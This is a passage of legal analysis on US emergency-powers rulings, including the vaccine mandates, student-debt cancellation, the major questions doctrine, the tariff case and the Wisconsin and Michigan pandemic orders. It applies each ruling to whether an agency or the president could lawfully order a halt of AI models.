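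The differences in breadth and fit are more convincing. The CMS rule covered people whose work could bring the virus to patients in CMS programmes, while the OSHA rule covered many people whose jobs probably exposed them to little more risk than daily life did. The case for the CMS rule therefore did not imply that CMS could regulate everyone, whereas the majority thought OSHA's argument had no obvious limit.

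The CMS rule was a condition of federal funding, which probably also helped it survive, though the Court barely discussed this. A hospital can in principle leave Medicare, whereas an employer can't opt out of OSHA's rules. When states run the facilities, the Constitution requires Congress to state funding conditions unambiguously, and the threatened loss of money must not amount to coercion. Somin thought the CMS rule met these requirements because a state that disobeyed would risk only the money for the facility concerned, not its whole Medicaid budget. He criticised the Court for ignoring these limits, which the states had raised.

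### Choosing an agency to order an AI halt

The same AI halt could be lawful from one agency and unlawful from another. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, helps protect government networks and essential services from attack. If a general law let it take "necessary measures" to secure those networks, it could plausibly shut off an AI system that was breaking into hospitals' computers. It would have much more trouble stopping the training of a model that might help someone design a pathogen, because that danger has little to do with network security, even though the model runs on computers. A court could say the agency was treating every AI danger as a cybersecurity problem, much as OSHA had treated a general disease as a workplace problem.

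Congress can solve this by writing the new task into the law. The Lieu–Moran bill would do so for the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes the cybersecurity agency. A court would then have less reason to ask what the department had traditionally done.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries and to foreign nationals. Blocking foreign access to a powerful model is close to that work, but stopping Americans from using it at home is not, unless their use would somehow pass the technology abroad. If, as Anthropic says, the June 2026 letter was about access by foreign nationals, it is easier to defend than an order to shut the models down for everyone. A challenger would look for signs that officials wanted a domestic shutdown and were using export law to get it. Their public statements could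 matter, since the majority in the OSHA case quoted President Biden's announcement, which had presented the rule as part of a plan to vaccinate more Americans.

A federal department that buys AI services is in a position more like that of CMS. It could require suppliers to be able to suspend a model, and to do so in government systems if tests reveal a serious danger. This condition would protect the service the department was buying and not apply to companies that sold it nothing. But its effect would depend on how much the supplier needed the contract. Few hospitals could manage without Medicare, whereas an AI developer with millions of other customers might give up the government's business and keep the model running. If the department required a supplier to withdraw the model from all its customers, the condition would go well beyond protecting the department's own systems, and the comparison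 with CMS would no longer support it.

Any agency that acts will need a good reason for the set of companies it chooses. The majority complained that OSHA had selected 84 million people "simply because they work for employers with more than 100 employees". An agency that halted every developer above a certain size would invite the same complaint, unless Congress had set the threshold or the agency could show that larger developers posed more danger. Choosing models by their test results would be legally safer, because it would be closer to the rule for crowded workplaces that the Court said OSHA could have issued.

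## Student-debt cancellation under an emergency statute

The plan to cancel student debt started from a stronger legal position than the eviction ban, because Congress had written the statute behind it for national emergencies. The Supreme Court still rejected the plan 6–3 in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), holding that the statute let the Secretary of Education adjust the rules on student loans but not cancel some $430 billion of debt.

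### The HEROES Act and the payment pause

Congress gave the Secretary of Education temporary powers to help borrowers during the Gulf War in 1991 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It then passed a broader law, the *Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students Act of 2003*, known as the HEROES Act, which cleared the House 421–1. The act's findings concern only national defence and the armed forces, but its powers cover any war, military operation or national emergency. It was due to expire in 2005, but Congress extended it, then made it permanent in 2007.

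The main provision, titled *Waiver authority for response to military contingencies and national emergencies* in the U.S. Code, allows the Secretary to "waive or modify any statutory or regulatory provision" that applies to the main federal student-aid programmes. A national emergency counts only if the president has declared it. The Secretary may then help people on military duty, people who live or work in a declared disaster area, and people who have suffered direct economic hardship. He must also be pursuing one of five purposes. The relevant one in this case was to ensure that the emergency did not leave borrowers "in a worse position financially" in relation to their loans. He can skip public comment and need not decide case by case, but he must publish a notice with the terms that will apply "in lieu of" the usual ones.

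Before the pandemic, education secretaries used the HEROES Act for small changes, such as cutting the number of tax forms borrowers had to file and letting students request a leave of absence without writing a letter. On March 20, 2020, Secretary Betsy DeVos suspended payments and interest on all federally held student loans. A week later Congress ordered the pause to continue through September, and the Trump and Biden administrations then extended it under the act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in 2022 that the government had granted this nationwide relief "without legal challenge". Cato thought the act could plausibly support a pause, but not a reduction in what borrowers owed.

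### The cancellation plan

On August 24, 2022, Secretary Miguel Cardona announced that the department would cancel up to $10,000 in student debt for each borrower whose income in 2020 or 2021 was below $125,000, or below $250,000 for a married couple. Borrowers who had ever received a Pell Grant, a federal grant for students with financial need, could have up to $20,000 cancelled. About 43 million people qualified, and some 20 million would have owed nothing afterwards.

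The Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Suspending Student Loan Payments and Canceling Debt* (2022) estimated the cancelled debt at about $430 billion and the cost to the government at about $400 billion in present value. The cost was lower partly because the government would eventually have forgiven some of the debt anyway, under plans that tie repayments to income.

Cardona reasoned that the payment pause was about to end and that, after more than two years without payments, some borrowers would be more likely to fall behind or default than before the pandemic. Cancellation would prevent that (Liu and Stiff, *Student Loan Cancellation Under the HEROES Act*, 2023). The Education Department's lawyers had concluded in January 2021 that the Secretary could not cancel loans on a mass scale, but they withdrew that opinion in 2022. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises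 the executive branch on legal questions, concluded that he could in *Use of the HEROES Act of 2003 to Cancel the Principal Amounts* (2022).

### How Missouri got into court

Six states sued to block the cancellation. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the challenged measure causes and that a court can remedy. States do not repay their residents' student loans, so it was not obvious how cancellation would injure them. Missouri pointed to MOHELA, a public corporation it had created, which earned fees by collecting payments on federal loans. Cancellation would close many of those accounts and cost MOHELA an estimated $44 million a year.

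The majority counted this as an injury to Missouri, because the state had set up MOHELA for a public purpose, controlled its board and could abolish it. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that MOHELA's finances were separate from the state's and that MOHELA could have sued for itself but had not. Missouri's attorney general had needed public-records requests to get documents from MOHELA. A company ordered to stop running an AI model would not need an argument like Missouri's, since the order would injure the company directly.

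### "Waive", "modify" and the two together

Cardona said he had "modified" the provisions that allow him to cancel loans in particular cases, such as a borrower's death, disability or bankruptcy, or the closure of a school. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on a 1994 telecommunications case in which the Court read "modify" as "to change moderately or in minor fashion". He concluded that the plan went far beyond that, because it turned a few narrow exceptions into a programme open to nearly every borrower.

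The power to "waive" did not help the government either. Earlier secretaries had identified a specific requirement and excused people from it, and Roberts found that Cardona had not done so. The Office of Legal Counsel had suggested an obvious requirement to waive, the department's regulation stating that a borrower "is obligated to repay the full amount" of a loan. But at oral argument the government conceded that a waiver under the HEROES Act could not cover the obligation to repay, and so may have given up its simplest argument. Roberts added that no specific provision of the main student-aid law imposed that obligation, but he did not discuss the regulation.

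The government's remaining argument was that "waive" and "modify" together let the Secretary reduce a requirement by any amount, since he could remove it entirely. Roberts replied that the plan also added sums and income limits that Congress had never enacted, so Cardona had in effect drafted "a new section of the Education Act from scratch". In Roberts's reading, the Secretary could replace old terms with new ones only as far as "modify" allowed. The government also cited the clause about terms "in lieu of" the usual ones, but Roberts dismissed it as a reporting requirement.

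Roberts thought the text was enough to decide the case, but he added the major questions doctrine as a second ground. By one estimate, the plan would cost $469 billion to $519 billion, about ten times the economic impact that had counted against the eviction ban. Congress had also considered many student-debt bills without enacting such a plan. The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to benefits because they burden no one's rights. The majority disagreed because control of public spending is one of Congress's most important powers. The government could not even make this argument for an AI halt, which would impose a heavy burden.

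### Kagan's case for broad emergency powers

Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, read the act as strictly limiting when the Secretary may act but giving him broad power when those limits are met. She thought "waive or modify" covered everything from slightly adjusting a requirement to removing it. She reasoned that Congress would hardly have let the Secretary abolish a rule or adjust it slightly while forbidding everything in between, and that it would not have told him to publish replacement terms unless it expected him to write some.

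Kagan tested the majority's reading on an emergency of the kind Congress had in mind after September 11. She imagined terrorists setting off a radioactive bomb in Chicago, causing millions of people to flee and lose their homes and probably their jobs. The Secretary then cancels $10,000 of debt for each borrower affected. Kagan thought the statute obviously allowed this, but the majority's reasoning would make it an unlawful new programme. She argued that DeVos's payment pause would be unlawful too, since it helped more people than the cancellation plan and was worth more than $10,000 to many of them. The majority said only that a challenge to the pause might "involve different considerations".

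More broadly, she argued that Congress cannot list in advance every measure an emergency may require. It might think of loan forgiveness but not of a payment pause or the "10 or 20 or 50" other things a Secretary could do, and the right amount of relief would depend on the crisis. A 2003 House committee report had said that the act would allow waivers "not yet contemplated". In *Major Questions in Crisis Governance*, the legal scholar Catherine Le goes further, arguing that because emergencies are by nature unprecedented and legislation is slow, a court that demands express authority in advance effectively stops agencies from responding quickly.

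The majority answered that the case was about who could make the decision, not whether borrowers needed help. It said that on Kagan's reading, a Secretary who found economic hardship in an emergency could rewrite almost any part of the student-aid law. Kagan had asked whether the Congress of 2003 would have wanted greater relief for a greater emergency. Roberts asked whether that Congress would have let a Secretary cancel $430 billion in loans "as a pandemic winds down to its end".

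The Pacific Legal Foundation (2023), a libertarian law firm, filed a brief against the plan for John Boehner, John Kline and Howard McKeon, three former representatives who, it says, wrote the act. Their views twenty years later are weak evidence of what Congress meant, and the statements from 2003 support both sides. Boehner said then that the Secretary would be able to "defer these payments", which sounds like a pause. But McKeon said the act would let the Secretary respond quickly should "a situation arise that has not been considered".

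Kagan's reading of "waive or modify" is more convincing than the majority's. The payment pause is also a problem for the majority. Roberts wrote that no earlier use of the act had come near the plan's size, but he left out the pause, which Kagan said had cost the government over $100 billion. Kagan could also point to a limit on the power, because relief had to be necessary to keep the emergency from leaving borrowers worse off on their loans. The defenders of the eviction ban could not point to a limit on the power they claimed.

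The plan's weakness was its poor fit with this limit. A borrower under the income cap whose pay had risen during the pandemic would get the same relief as one who had lost a job. In a footnote, the majority doubted that cancellation was "necessary", because the government had earlier relied on the pause to protect borrowers, but it did not decide the case on that ground. Kagan disagreed with the footnote but said it would have been a far better basis for the ruling, because it would have left the Secretary his powers for future emergencies. That basis would also have been easier to defend than the majority's narrow reading of the text.

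The need for speed is a weak argument for this plan. Cardona announced it 29 months after the president declared the emergency, while Congress took only a week to put DeVos's pause into law. Congress had ample time to cancel student debt and did not. But an attack on Chicago might require action within days, and the majority's narrow definition of "modify" would still apply.

### A clear trigger and an unclear remedy

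President Trump had declared COVID-19 a national emergency in March 2020, and the declaration was still in force when Cardona acted. The act's trigger was clear, and the majority did not suggest that it was unmet. The Court rejected the plan because it exceeded the remedy, meaning the action that a statute permits once its trigger is met. The same issue later decided the tariff case. A legislature can define an emergency carefully and still leave it unclear what officials may do in one.

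A hypothetical law requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, wait 30 days before releasing them, and report serious incidents within ten days. If the president declares an AI emergency, the Secretary of Commerce may "modify" any of these requirements. Criminals then use a newly released model to shut down hospital computers. The president declares an emergency, and the Secretary orders every developer to stop running models of that kind.

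The trigger is met, but on Roberts's reading the order would probably fail, because a ban on running models that have already passed their tests is a different kind of rule from the existing duties. The Secretary could demand incident reports within a day, add a test, or extend the waiting period from 30 days to 45. Those are moderate changes to existing duties, and Roberts gave longer time limits as an example of how earlier secretaries had properly used the HEROES Act.

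Writing "waive or modify" into the law would add little power to halt AI. A waiver excuses people from a duty, so it might let a developer skip the waiting period to release an urgent security fix, but it could not require anyone to stop. Even Kagan's reading might not authorize a halt, because the range she described runs from relaxing a requirement to removing it, while a halt imposes a new and much stricter one. The government would have to argue that the power to replace old terms with new ones includes the power to prohibit what the old terms allowed.

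A halt statute can avoid the problem by expressly authorizing the Secretary to order a developer to suspend the training, release or operation of a model. It should also specify whether an order can cover a whole class of models, because a court might otherwise limit it to one. Kagan's worry about unforeseeable measures applies less here than it did to student loans, because the main ways of stopping an AI system are few and already known. Congress could still overlook a measure, such as an order to delete copies of a model's weights or to make a cloud company cut off a customer. It should name the most drastic measures it is willing to allow and use general language only for smaller adjustments.

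## The major questions doctrine and whether emergencies are exempt

The rulings against the eviction ban, the OSHA vaccine rule and the student-debt plan all drew on the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" when the history, breadth or economic and political significance of its action gives judges reason to doubt that Congress meant to allow it. In those cases, a plausible reading of the statute is not enough. In the tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the government asked the Supreme Court not to apply the doctrine to emergency statutes or to foreign affairs. An order to stop an AI system could easily involve both.

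According to Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in that case, the doctrine makes a difference when the executive claims a specific power of major significance under a statute that does not mention the power but is worded broadly enough to cover it. In an ordinary case, the government would win on that wording. If the words do not cover the power, the government loses even without the doctrine.

### From telephone rates to coal

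Kavanaugh traces the doctrine to 1980, when a plurality of the Court refused to assume, without a clear mandate, that Congress had given the Secretary of Labor unprecedented power over American industry. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), from which Roberts later took his definition of "modify", the Court held that a power to modify rate-filing requirements did not let the Federal Communications Commission end rate regulation.

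In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco. The law's definition of a drug included any product, other than food, meant to change the body or how it works, which seems to cover nicotine. But the agency had said for years that it had no power over tobacco, and the Court did not believe that Congress had granted so large a power so cryptically. In *Utility Air* (2014), the Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it could control greenhouse gases from millions of small sources, including shops, schools and churches. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court expects Congress "to speak clearly" if it wants an agency to make decisions of vast significance.

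*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first majority opinion to call this the major questions doctrine. A clean-air law required the EPA to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency read this as permission to move the whole country's electricity generation away from coal. The majority accepted that the words could mean this, but was sceptical because the EPA had relied on a little-used provision that it had never before read so broadly, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the measure fell within the EPA's traditional work, and that the majority's special rule had magically appeared.

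### Signs of a major question

The Court has set no dollar amount above which a question becomes major. It cited hundreds of billions of dollars for the student-debt plan, but only "billions of dollars in compliance costs" for the power-plant rule.

Once a measure is plainly major, Kavanaugh uses four clues to decide whether a general statute authorises it clearly enough. He asks whether officials have found a new power in an old law, as OSHA did, and how the executive interpreted that law before. He also asks whether the measure fits the agency's usual work, which counted against the CDC when it regulated housing, and whether the wording is obscure. Gorsuch uses much the same list, but says it is not exhaustive and that meeting one item does not guarantee success.

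Congress does not have to use particular words. Gorsuch said that "tariff", "duty", "tax on imported goods" or a similar phrase would have been clear enough in IEEPA. A neighbouring provision can also help show what Congress meant. A 1962 trade law lets the president take the action he deems necessary to "adjust the imports" of a product, and in 1976 the Court held unanimously that this included charging licence fees. The majority in the tariff case accepted that reading partly because another subsection of the law mentions duties. Kavanaugh also cited the vaccine rule for health workers, a plainly major measure that the Court allowed under general words about health and safety.

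### A clear-statement rule or ordinary context

The justices who apply the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch considers it a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power by requiring a clear statement. He argues that once a court lets the president take a power from doubtful wording, Congress can hardly get it back, because the president can veto any bill to reclaim it. Kavanaugh thought this understated Congress's strength, since either house can refuse to fund a programme. Refusing funds would do little against an AI halt, because ordering one costs the government almost nothing.

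Gorsuch argues that courts have long applied similar rules to people who act on someone else's behalf. In 1786 an English court held that a cutlers' company could not seize a member's supposedly shoddy forks, because Parliament had given it broad power to regulate its members but no express power of forfeiture. In 1841 another English court held that a mine's manager could not borrow on the owners' credit without express authority, even to deal with an emergency.

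Barrett regards the doctrine as part of reading words in context. In her concurrence in the student-debt case, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says "make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter takes the children on a two-day trip to an amusement park, with a night in a hotel. Even if the children had fun, Barrett thought the parent had probably not authorised the trip. In the same way, a reader who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress will expect Congress to make the biggest decisions itself.

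Gorsuch answered that the example works only because people already believe that a babysitter needs clear permission for anything extraordinary. If the parent had left the children with their other parent, the same trip might have been fine. He also argued that common sense should have led the Court to rule for the agency in the tobacco case, because nicotine is a drug both in ordinary speech and under the statutory definition. Barrett replied that she had never relied on common sense alone, and that context includes the Constitution and legal conventions. Her broader view of context explains the tobacco case better than Gorsuch allows, because it takes into account that the agency had long denied having the power.

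The two accounts could differ where context points to a power that no provision states. Suppose the parent had also left $2,000 for the weekend. Barrett could infer from the money that the parent expected something like the trip, whereas Gorsuch might still want express permission. Similarly, suppose an AI law tells an agency to "manage" catastrophic risks from AI systems, and a later section compensates customers whenever the agency suspends a service. Barrett could reasonably find a power to suspend, because the compensation section would make little sense without one. Gorsuch might well refuse, since the law never grants that power directly. Barrett says that "less obvious" clues can be enough, and that Gorsuch wants Congress to speak precisely to every major power it grants.

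Critics object that the doctrine has no clear basis in law. Kagan thinks the Court has used it to override the best reading of statutes. Barrett, objecting to Gorsuch's version, asks why judges should make it harder for Congress to grant a power that the Constitution allows it to grant. Gorsuch answers that courts already require clear statements in other areas, such as laws that apply retroactively, and that the doctrine's critics on the Court apply those rules too. His examples show that such rules are common, but not that judges were entitled to create this one.

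It is also unclear where the doctrine's boundary lies. Legal Planet criticized the eviction ruling on the ground that "vast" significance is somewhat subjective, and that criticism applies to every major questions case. Kavanaugh raised a similar difficulty in the tariff case when he asked how the Court could treat import quotas differently from tariffs, since quotas rest on the same words in IEEPA and can affect the economy even more.

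### What the justices decided about tariffs

President Trump's emergency tariffs at one point reached 145% on most Chinese goods. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The government argued that this includes imposing tariffs, but six justices disagreed.

Chief Justice Roberts relied on the text in the part of his opinion that all six joined. The clause contains nine verbs, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and the eight other than "regulate" do not involve raising revenue. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate trading in securities but not tax it. The government also argued that a tariff is milder than the outright ban IEEPA permits. The majority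 replied that a tax is a different kind of measure from a ban.

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part in which Roberts applied the major questions doctrine. He wrote that when Congress lets the president set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and sets strict limits, for example a maximum rate of 15% for 150 days. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years. The government had emphasised the stakes, citing projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade agreements worth $15 trillion.

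Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. She combined the clause's nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction and counted 99 possible powers, 98 of which clearly did not raise revenue. Gorsuch said she had all but applied the doctrine, because she also relied on the lack of precedent and on how Congress usually delegates. Kagan denied it. She used some of the same evidence, but to decide which reading was better, not to demand special clarity from the government. Jackson added in her own opinion that congressional committee reports from 1941 and 1977 described a power to control or freeze foreign property, not to tax imports.

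Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, considered tariffs a traditional way to regulate imports. In 1975 an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 10% tariff under the same words in an older law, and Congress reused those words in IEEPA two years later. He found it odd that a president could ban all Chinese imports but not charge one dollar on them. He agreed the question was major, but thought all four clues favoured the president. Gorsuch accepted only one of them, that tariffs suit the president's role. Congress had first used the wording in 1941, and Nixon's was the only earlier tariff the government had defended under it.

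In a separate dissent, Thomas argued that Congress may freely delegate power over foreign trade because importing goods is a privilege. But he thinks Congress may not delegate the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property, and he counts rules on trade between states among them. His support for presidential tariffs therefore might not extend to an order that stops an American company from running an AI model for American customers.

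### The case for an emergency exception

The government argued that Congress writes emergency statutes broadly on purpose, because it cannot foresee the next crisis. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected almost the same argument in the student-debt case. He also rejected the argument that statutes on the gravest problems deserve the broadest reading: "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning from the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

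The best argument for an exception, made by Catherine Le, is that legislation is too slow for emergencies. This is persuasive for the first weeks of a crisis, but the government asked for a looser reading of statutes that presidents can keep using for decades, long after Congress has had time to act. A temporary exception would answer Le's concern better, although no justice proposed one.

Only three justices endorsed this part of Roberts's opinion. The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), overstates the rejection of an emergency exception by calling it a holding. Challengers have better support in the student-debt ruling, where six justices joined the majority opinion. Kavanaugh was one of them, and neither of his two reasons for upholding the tariffs was an emergency exception.

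### Foreign affairs

The justices split more sharply over foreign affairs. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and that Congress usually wants the president to have flexibility in that field. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court let the government detain an American who had taken up arms with the Taliban, under a law that authorised "necessary and appropriate force" but did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although it admitted that no statute specifically authorised this.

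Roberts replied that the president has some independent powers over foreign affairs, but that the government had conceded these do not include imposing tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the president has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces, and he thought both of Kavanaugh's examples involved such powers. He also asked whether a general exception would have covered the power-plant rule and the pandemic measures, since climate change and COVID-19 are global problems. Kavanaugh answered that Gorsuch's test would cause chaos, because lawyers disagree about which powers the president holds independently.

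Both problems are real, but a general exception is the riskier choice because officials can connect almost any large danger to foreign countries, and AI development is an obvious example.

| Proposition | Justices who supported it in the tariff case | Majority? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA does not authorise tariffs | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Yes (6) |
| The major questions doctrine rules out the tariffs | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No (3) |
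| Ordinary interpretation is enough to rule them out | Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | No (3) |
| Emergency statutes are not exempt from the doctrine | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No (3), but the student-debt majority had rejected a similar argument |
| Foreign affairs statutes are exempt | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh | No (3) |

Kavanaugh counted differently, adding his own group of three to Kagan's, which does not accept the doctrine at all, and concluded that six justices would not apply it in foreign affairs. The count is correct, but it does not mean that a president can expect six votes, because Kagan's group had just used ordinary statutory interpretation to rule against a president under a foreign affairs statute. Kavanaugh said only that the question remained at least open.

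The Congressional Research Service identified the next disputes three days after the ruling. Trump had already imposed new tariffs under section 122 of a 1974 trade law, which expressly allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. The main question is therefore whether the president has met that condition, not whether the law permits tariffs. It is unclear whether trade deficits count, and the government had said in the earlier litigation that they were conceptually distinct from balance-of-payments deficits. Trump also continued to use IEEPA to suspend the duty-free allowance for shipments worth up to $800. A company had challenged that suspension in 2025, and the trade court may now have to decide whether the tariff ruling forbids it.

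### An AI halt defended as national security

The tariff ruling would not by itself protect an AI company from an order under IEEPA. The act expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest, and the majority declined to define the limits of his power to regulate imports. A ban on serving foreign customers would resemble the listed powers much more than a tariff does. Cutting off American customers would be harder to defend, because the government would have to identify the foreign interest in the property.

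Arnold & Porter expects challengers to argue that export restrictions, too, need clear authorisation from Congress. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett might agree if the order were large enough to raise a major question, though an order against one little-used system might not be. But Kavanaugh's and Kagan's groups would both ask what the statute's words meant, and members of Kagan's group have often read broad language generously, as in the eviction and student-debt cases. Those six justices could therefore uphold an order that clearly fitted the text of an export law, however large its effects.

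The government would have a weaker case if it relied on a domestic safety law and merely described the danger as a threat to national security. Kavanaugh's exception covers foreign affairs statutes, and he stressed that IEEPA expressly relates to foreign affairs. He strongly supports the doctrine and would presumably apply it to an ordinary domestic law, as would the other five justices who joined the student-debt ruling.

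Gorsuch's test would help the government only in some cases. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, so an export order would not qualify merely because it affected other countries. If an enemy were using an AI system to attack American forces, the president could also rely on his authority as commander in chief, and Gorsuch might then apply the doctrine less strictly.

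*United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) suggests a safer approach. The Court upheld a presidential ban on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Kavanaugh cites the case to support broad presidential discretion in foreign affairs, but Gorsuch points out that the statute authorizing the ban was narrow. It covered one class of goods and two countries, and it required the president to find first that a ban might help restore peace. Congress could write a similar law that let the president cut off named countries' access to frontier models after finding a specified danger. Such a law would probably satisfy both Gorsuch's demand for a clear statement and the justices who simply read the text.

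## The Wisconsin and Michigan rulings against open-ended state emergencies

Governors and state health officers issued most of the stay-at-home and business-closure orders of 2020. State courts reviewed many of them under state law, where the federal major questions doctrine played little part. In Wisconsin and Michigan, judges considered how officials had issued their orders and how long an emergency could last without the legislature's consent.

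### Wisconsin's stay-at-home order

Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers declared a public health emergency on March 12, 2020, which under state law could last 60 days unless the legislature extended it. On March 24 Andrea Palm, who led the state health department, ordered residents to stay at home until April 24, relying partly on the governor's declaration. Her next order, on April 16, was to run until May 26, two weeks after the governor's emergency would expire, and she based it on the state's communicable disease law alone. It banned non-essential travel and closed every business that Palm had not classed as essential. It allowed golf courses to open, but not driving ranges or miniature golf. Anyone who disobeyed risked 30 days in jail.

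The legislature sued directly in the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Secretary-Designee Andrea Palm*, the court ruled 4–3 on May 13, 2020, that the order was unenforceable because Palm had issued it by the wrong procedure and had exceeded her powers under the disease law.

Palm had not followed the steps Wisconsin agencies must take to make a "rule", which includes any "general order of general application". She argued that her order was not of general application because it responded to one temporary situation. The majority, following a 1979 zoning case, considered whom an order covers, not what prompted it. An order applies generally if it describes a class of people in general terms and new people can join the class. Palm's order met this test because it applied to anyone who entered the state. An order to named people would have been exempt.

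Wisconsin has a quicker procedure for emergency rules, which take effect without the usual notice and hearing and last 150 days unless a legislative committee extends them. The legislature's lawyer thought Palm could have completed this procedure in about 12 days. Justice Rebecca Dallet, in dissent, cited an estimate of 18 to 49 days and pointed out that a legislative committee could then suspend the rule. The majority replied that the governor's 60-day emergency had given Palm more than enough time. That reply is fair, because the governor's powers could cover the first weeks while the department wrote a rule.

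The majority noted that the disease law let the department quarantine people who were infected or suspected of being infected, whereas Palm had confined everyone. Palm also relied on a clause allowing "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases". But a 2011 Wisconsin statute forbids agencies to enforce any requirement that a statute or a properly made rule does not explicitly permit, and the majority took this to mean that it should read vague grants of power narrowly. The legislature had in effect enacted a version of the major questions doctrine that applies to small measures as well as large ones. The court left in place Palm's closure of schools, which the disease law expressly lets the department order.

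Dallet had a good textual reply to the procedural argument. The disease law lets the department make rules "or issue orders", and either may apply to the whole state. If every statewide order is a rule, it is hard to see why the legislature provided for statewide orders separately. She also noted that the state health board closed schools, theatres and other public places across Wisconsin in 1918 to fight influenza. Justice Brian Hagedorn, also dissenting, thought an order was of general application only if it governed future situations. He added that the legislature had no standing to argue that Palm had exceeded the disease law, since only people harmed by the order could do that.

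The ruling took effect at once, although the legislature had asked for a delay of at least six days so the department could write a replacement. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote the majority opinion, but she said in a separate concurrence that she would have delayed enforcement until May 20. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley pointed out that Roggensack's vote would have made a majority for a delay. Local governments rushed to issue their own orders, which left businesses unsure how to operate, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

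In October 2020, Palm issued another order, limiting indoor public gatherings to 25% of a building's capacity, or to 10 people where it had no set capacity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2021 that this order was also a rule issued without the required rulemaking. In *James v. Heinrich* (2021), the court held that local health officers could not close schools, because the legislature had expressly given that power to the state department but not to them. In *Becker v. Dane County* (2022), it upheld their power to issue other public health orders.

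### One cause, one 60-day emergency

Evers let his first emergency expire in May 2020, then declared new ones on July 30 and September 22 and kept renewing them. In early February 2021 the legislature revoked the current emergency by joint resolution, and he declared another the same day. It was his sixth over COVID-19, by the count in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Non-Party Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2021).

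Jeré Fabick was able to sue as a Wisconsin taxpayer because the state had paid part of the cost of deploying the National Guard under the declarations. In *Jeré Fabick v. Tony Evers* (2021), the court held 4–3 that a governor may not restart the 60 days by declaring a new emergency over the same "enabling condition", the situation that allows a declaration. The statute lets the legislature end an emergency, or refuse to extend it, even while the danger continues. Hagedorn, who had voted to uphold Palm's order, wrote the opinion. PBS Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Confirms Time Limit on Governor's Emergency Powers* reported that he described the governor's authority as "expansive, but temporary". A governor also could not avoid the limit with "modest updates to the 'whereas' clauses", a line quoted in the MacIver Institute's *State Supreme Court Ends Evers' Never-Ending Emergency Orders*.

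The three dissenters applied the limit to each "occurrence" of illness, so a governor could declare a new emergency when the outbreak changed. The majority answered that a governor may also declare an emergency over an "imminent threat", before anything has occurred, so the limit could not depend on occurrences alone. The dissenters' reading fits the July declaration better than the later ones, because eighty days had passed since the first emergency ended and Evers cited new problems with the virus. By autumn, though, he was replacing each emergency before it expired. If that had been lawful, the 60-day limit would have done very little to restrict a governor.

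### Michigan's two emergency laws

Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on two laws at once. Michigan's Emergency Management Act of 1976 requires the governor to end an emergency after 28 days unless both houses of the legislature approve an extension. The Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945 had no deadline. The legislature passed it after a 1943 riot in Detroit in which 34 people died. During the riot, the governor had been reluctant to declare martial law to get federal troops. The act let a governor issue "reasonable" orders that the governor considered "necessary to protect life and property" or to bring an emergency under control. The orders lasted until the governor declared the emergency over.

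Whitmer declared an emergency under both acts on March 10, 2020. In April she asked the legislature for another 70 days, but it extended the emergency only through April 30. That day she ended the emergency under the 1976 act, immediately declared a new one under it for the same pandemic, and kept the emergency under the 1945 act in force. Health-care providers she had barred from performing non-essential procedures sued in federal court, along with a patient waiting for a knee replacement. The federal judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court to settle the questions of state law.

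In *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), all seven justices agreed that Whitmer could not use the 1976 act after April 30. She had argued that the act obliged her to redeclare, because it says the governor "shall" declare an emergency if one exists. The court replied that this reading would make the 28-day limit meaningless. She also called the limit an unconstitutional legislative veto, which lets legislators cancel an executive decision without passing a law. The court disagreed because her authority had expired without the legislature cancelling anything.

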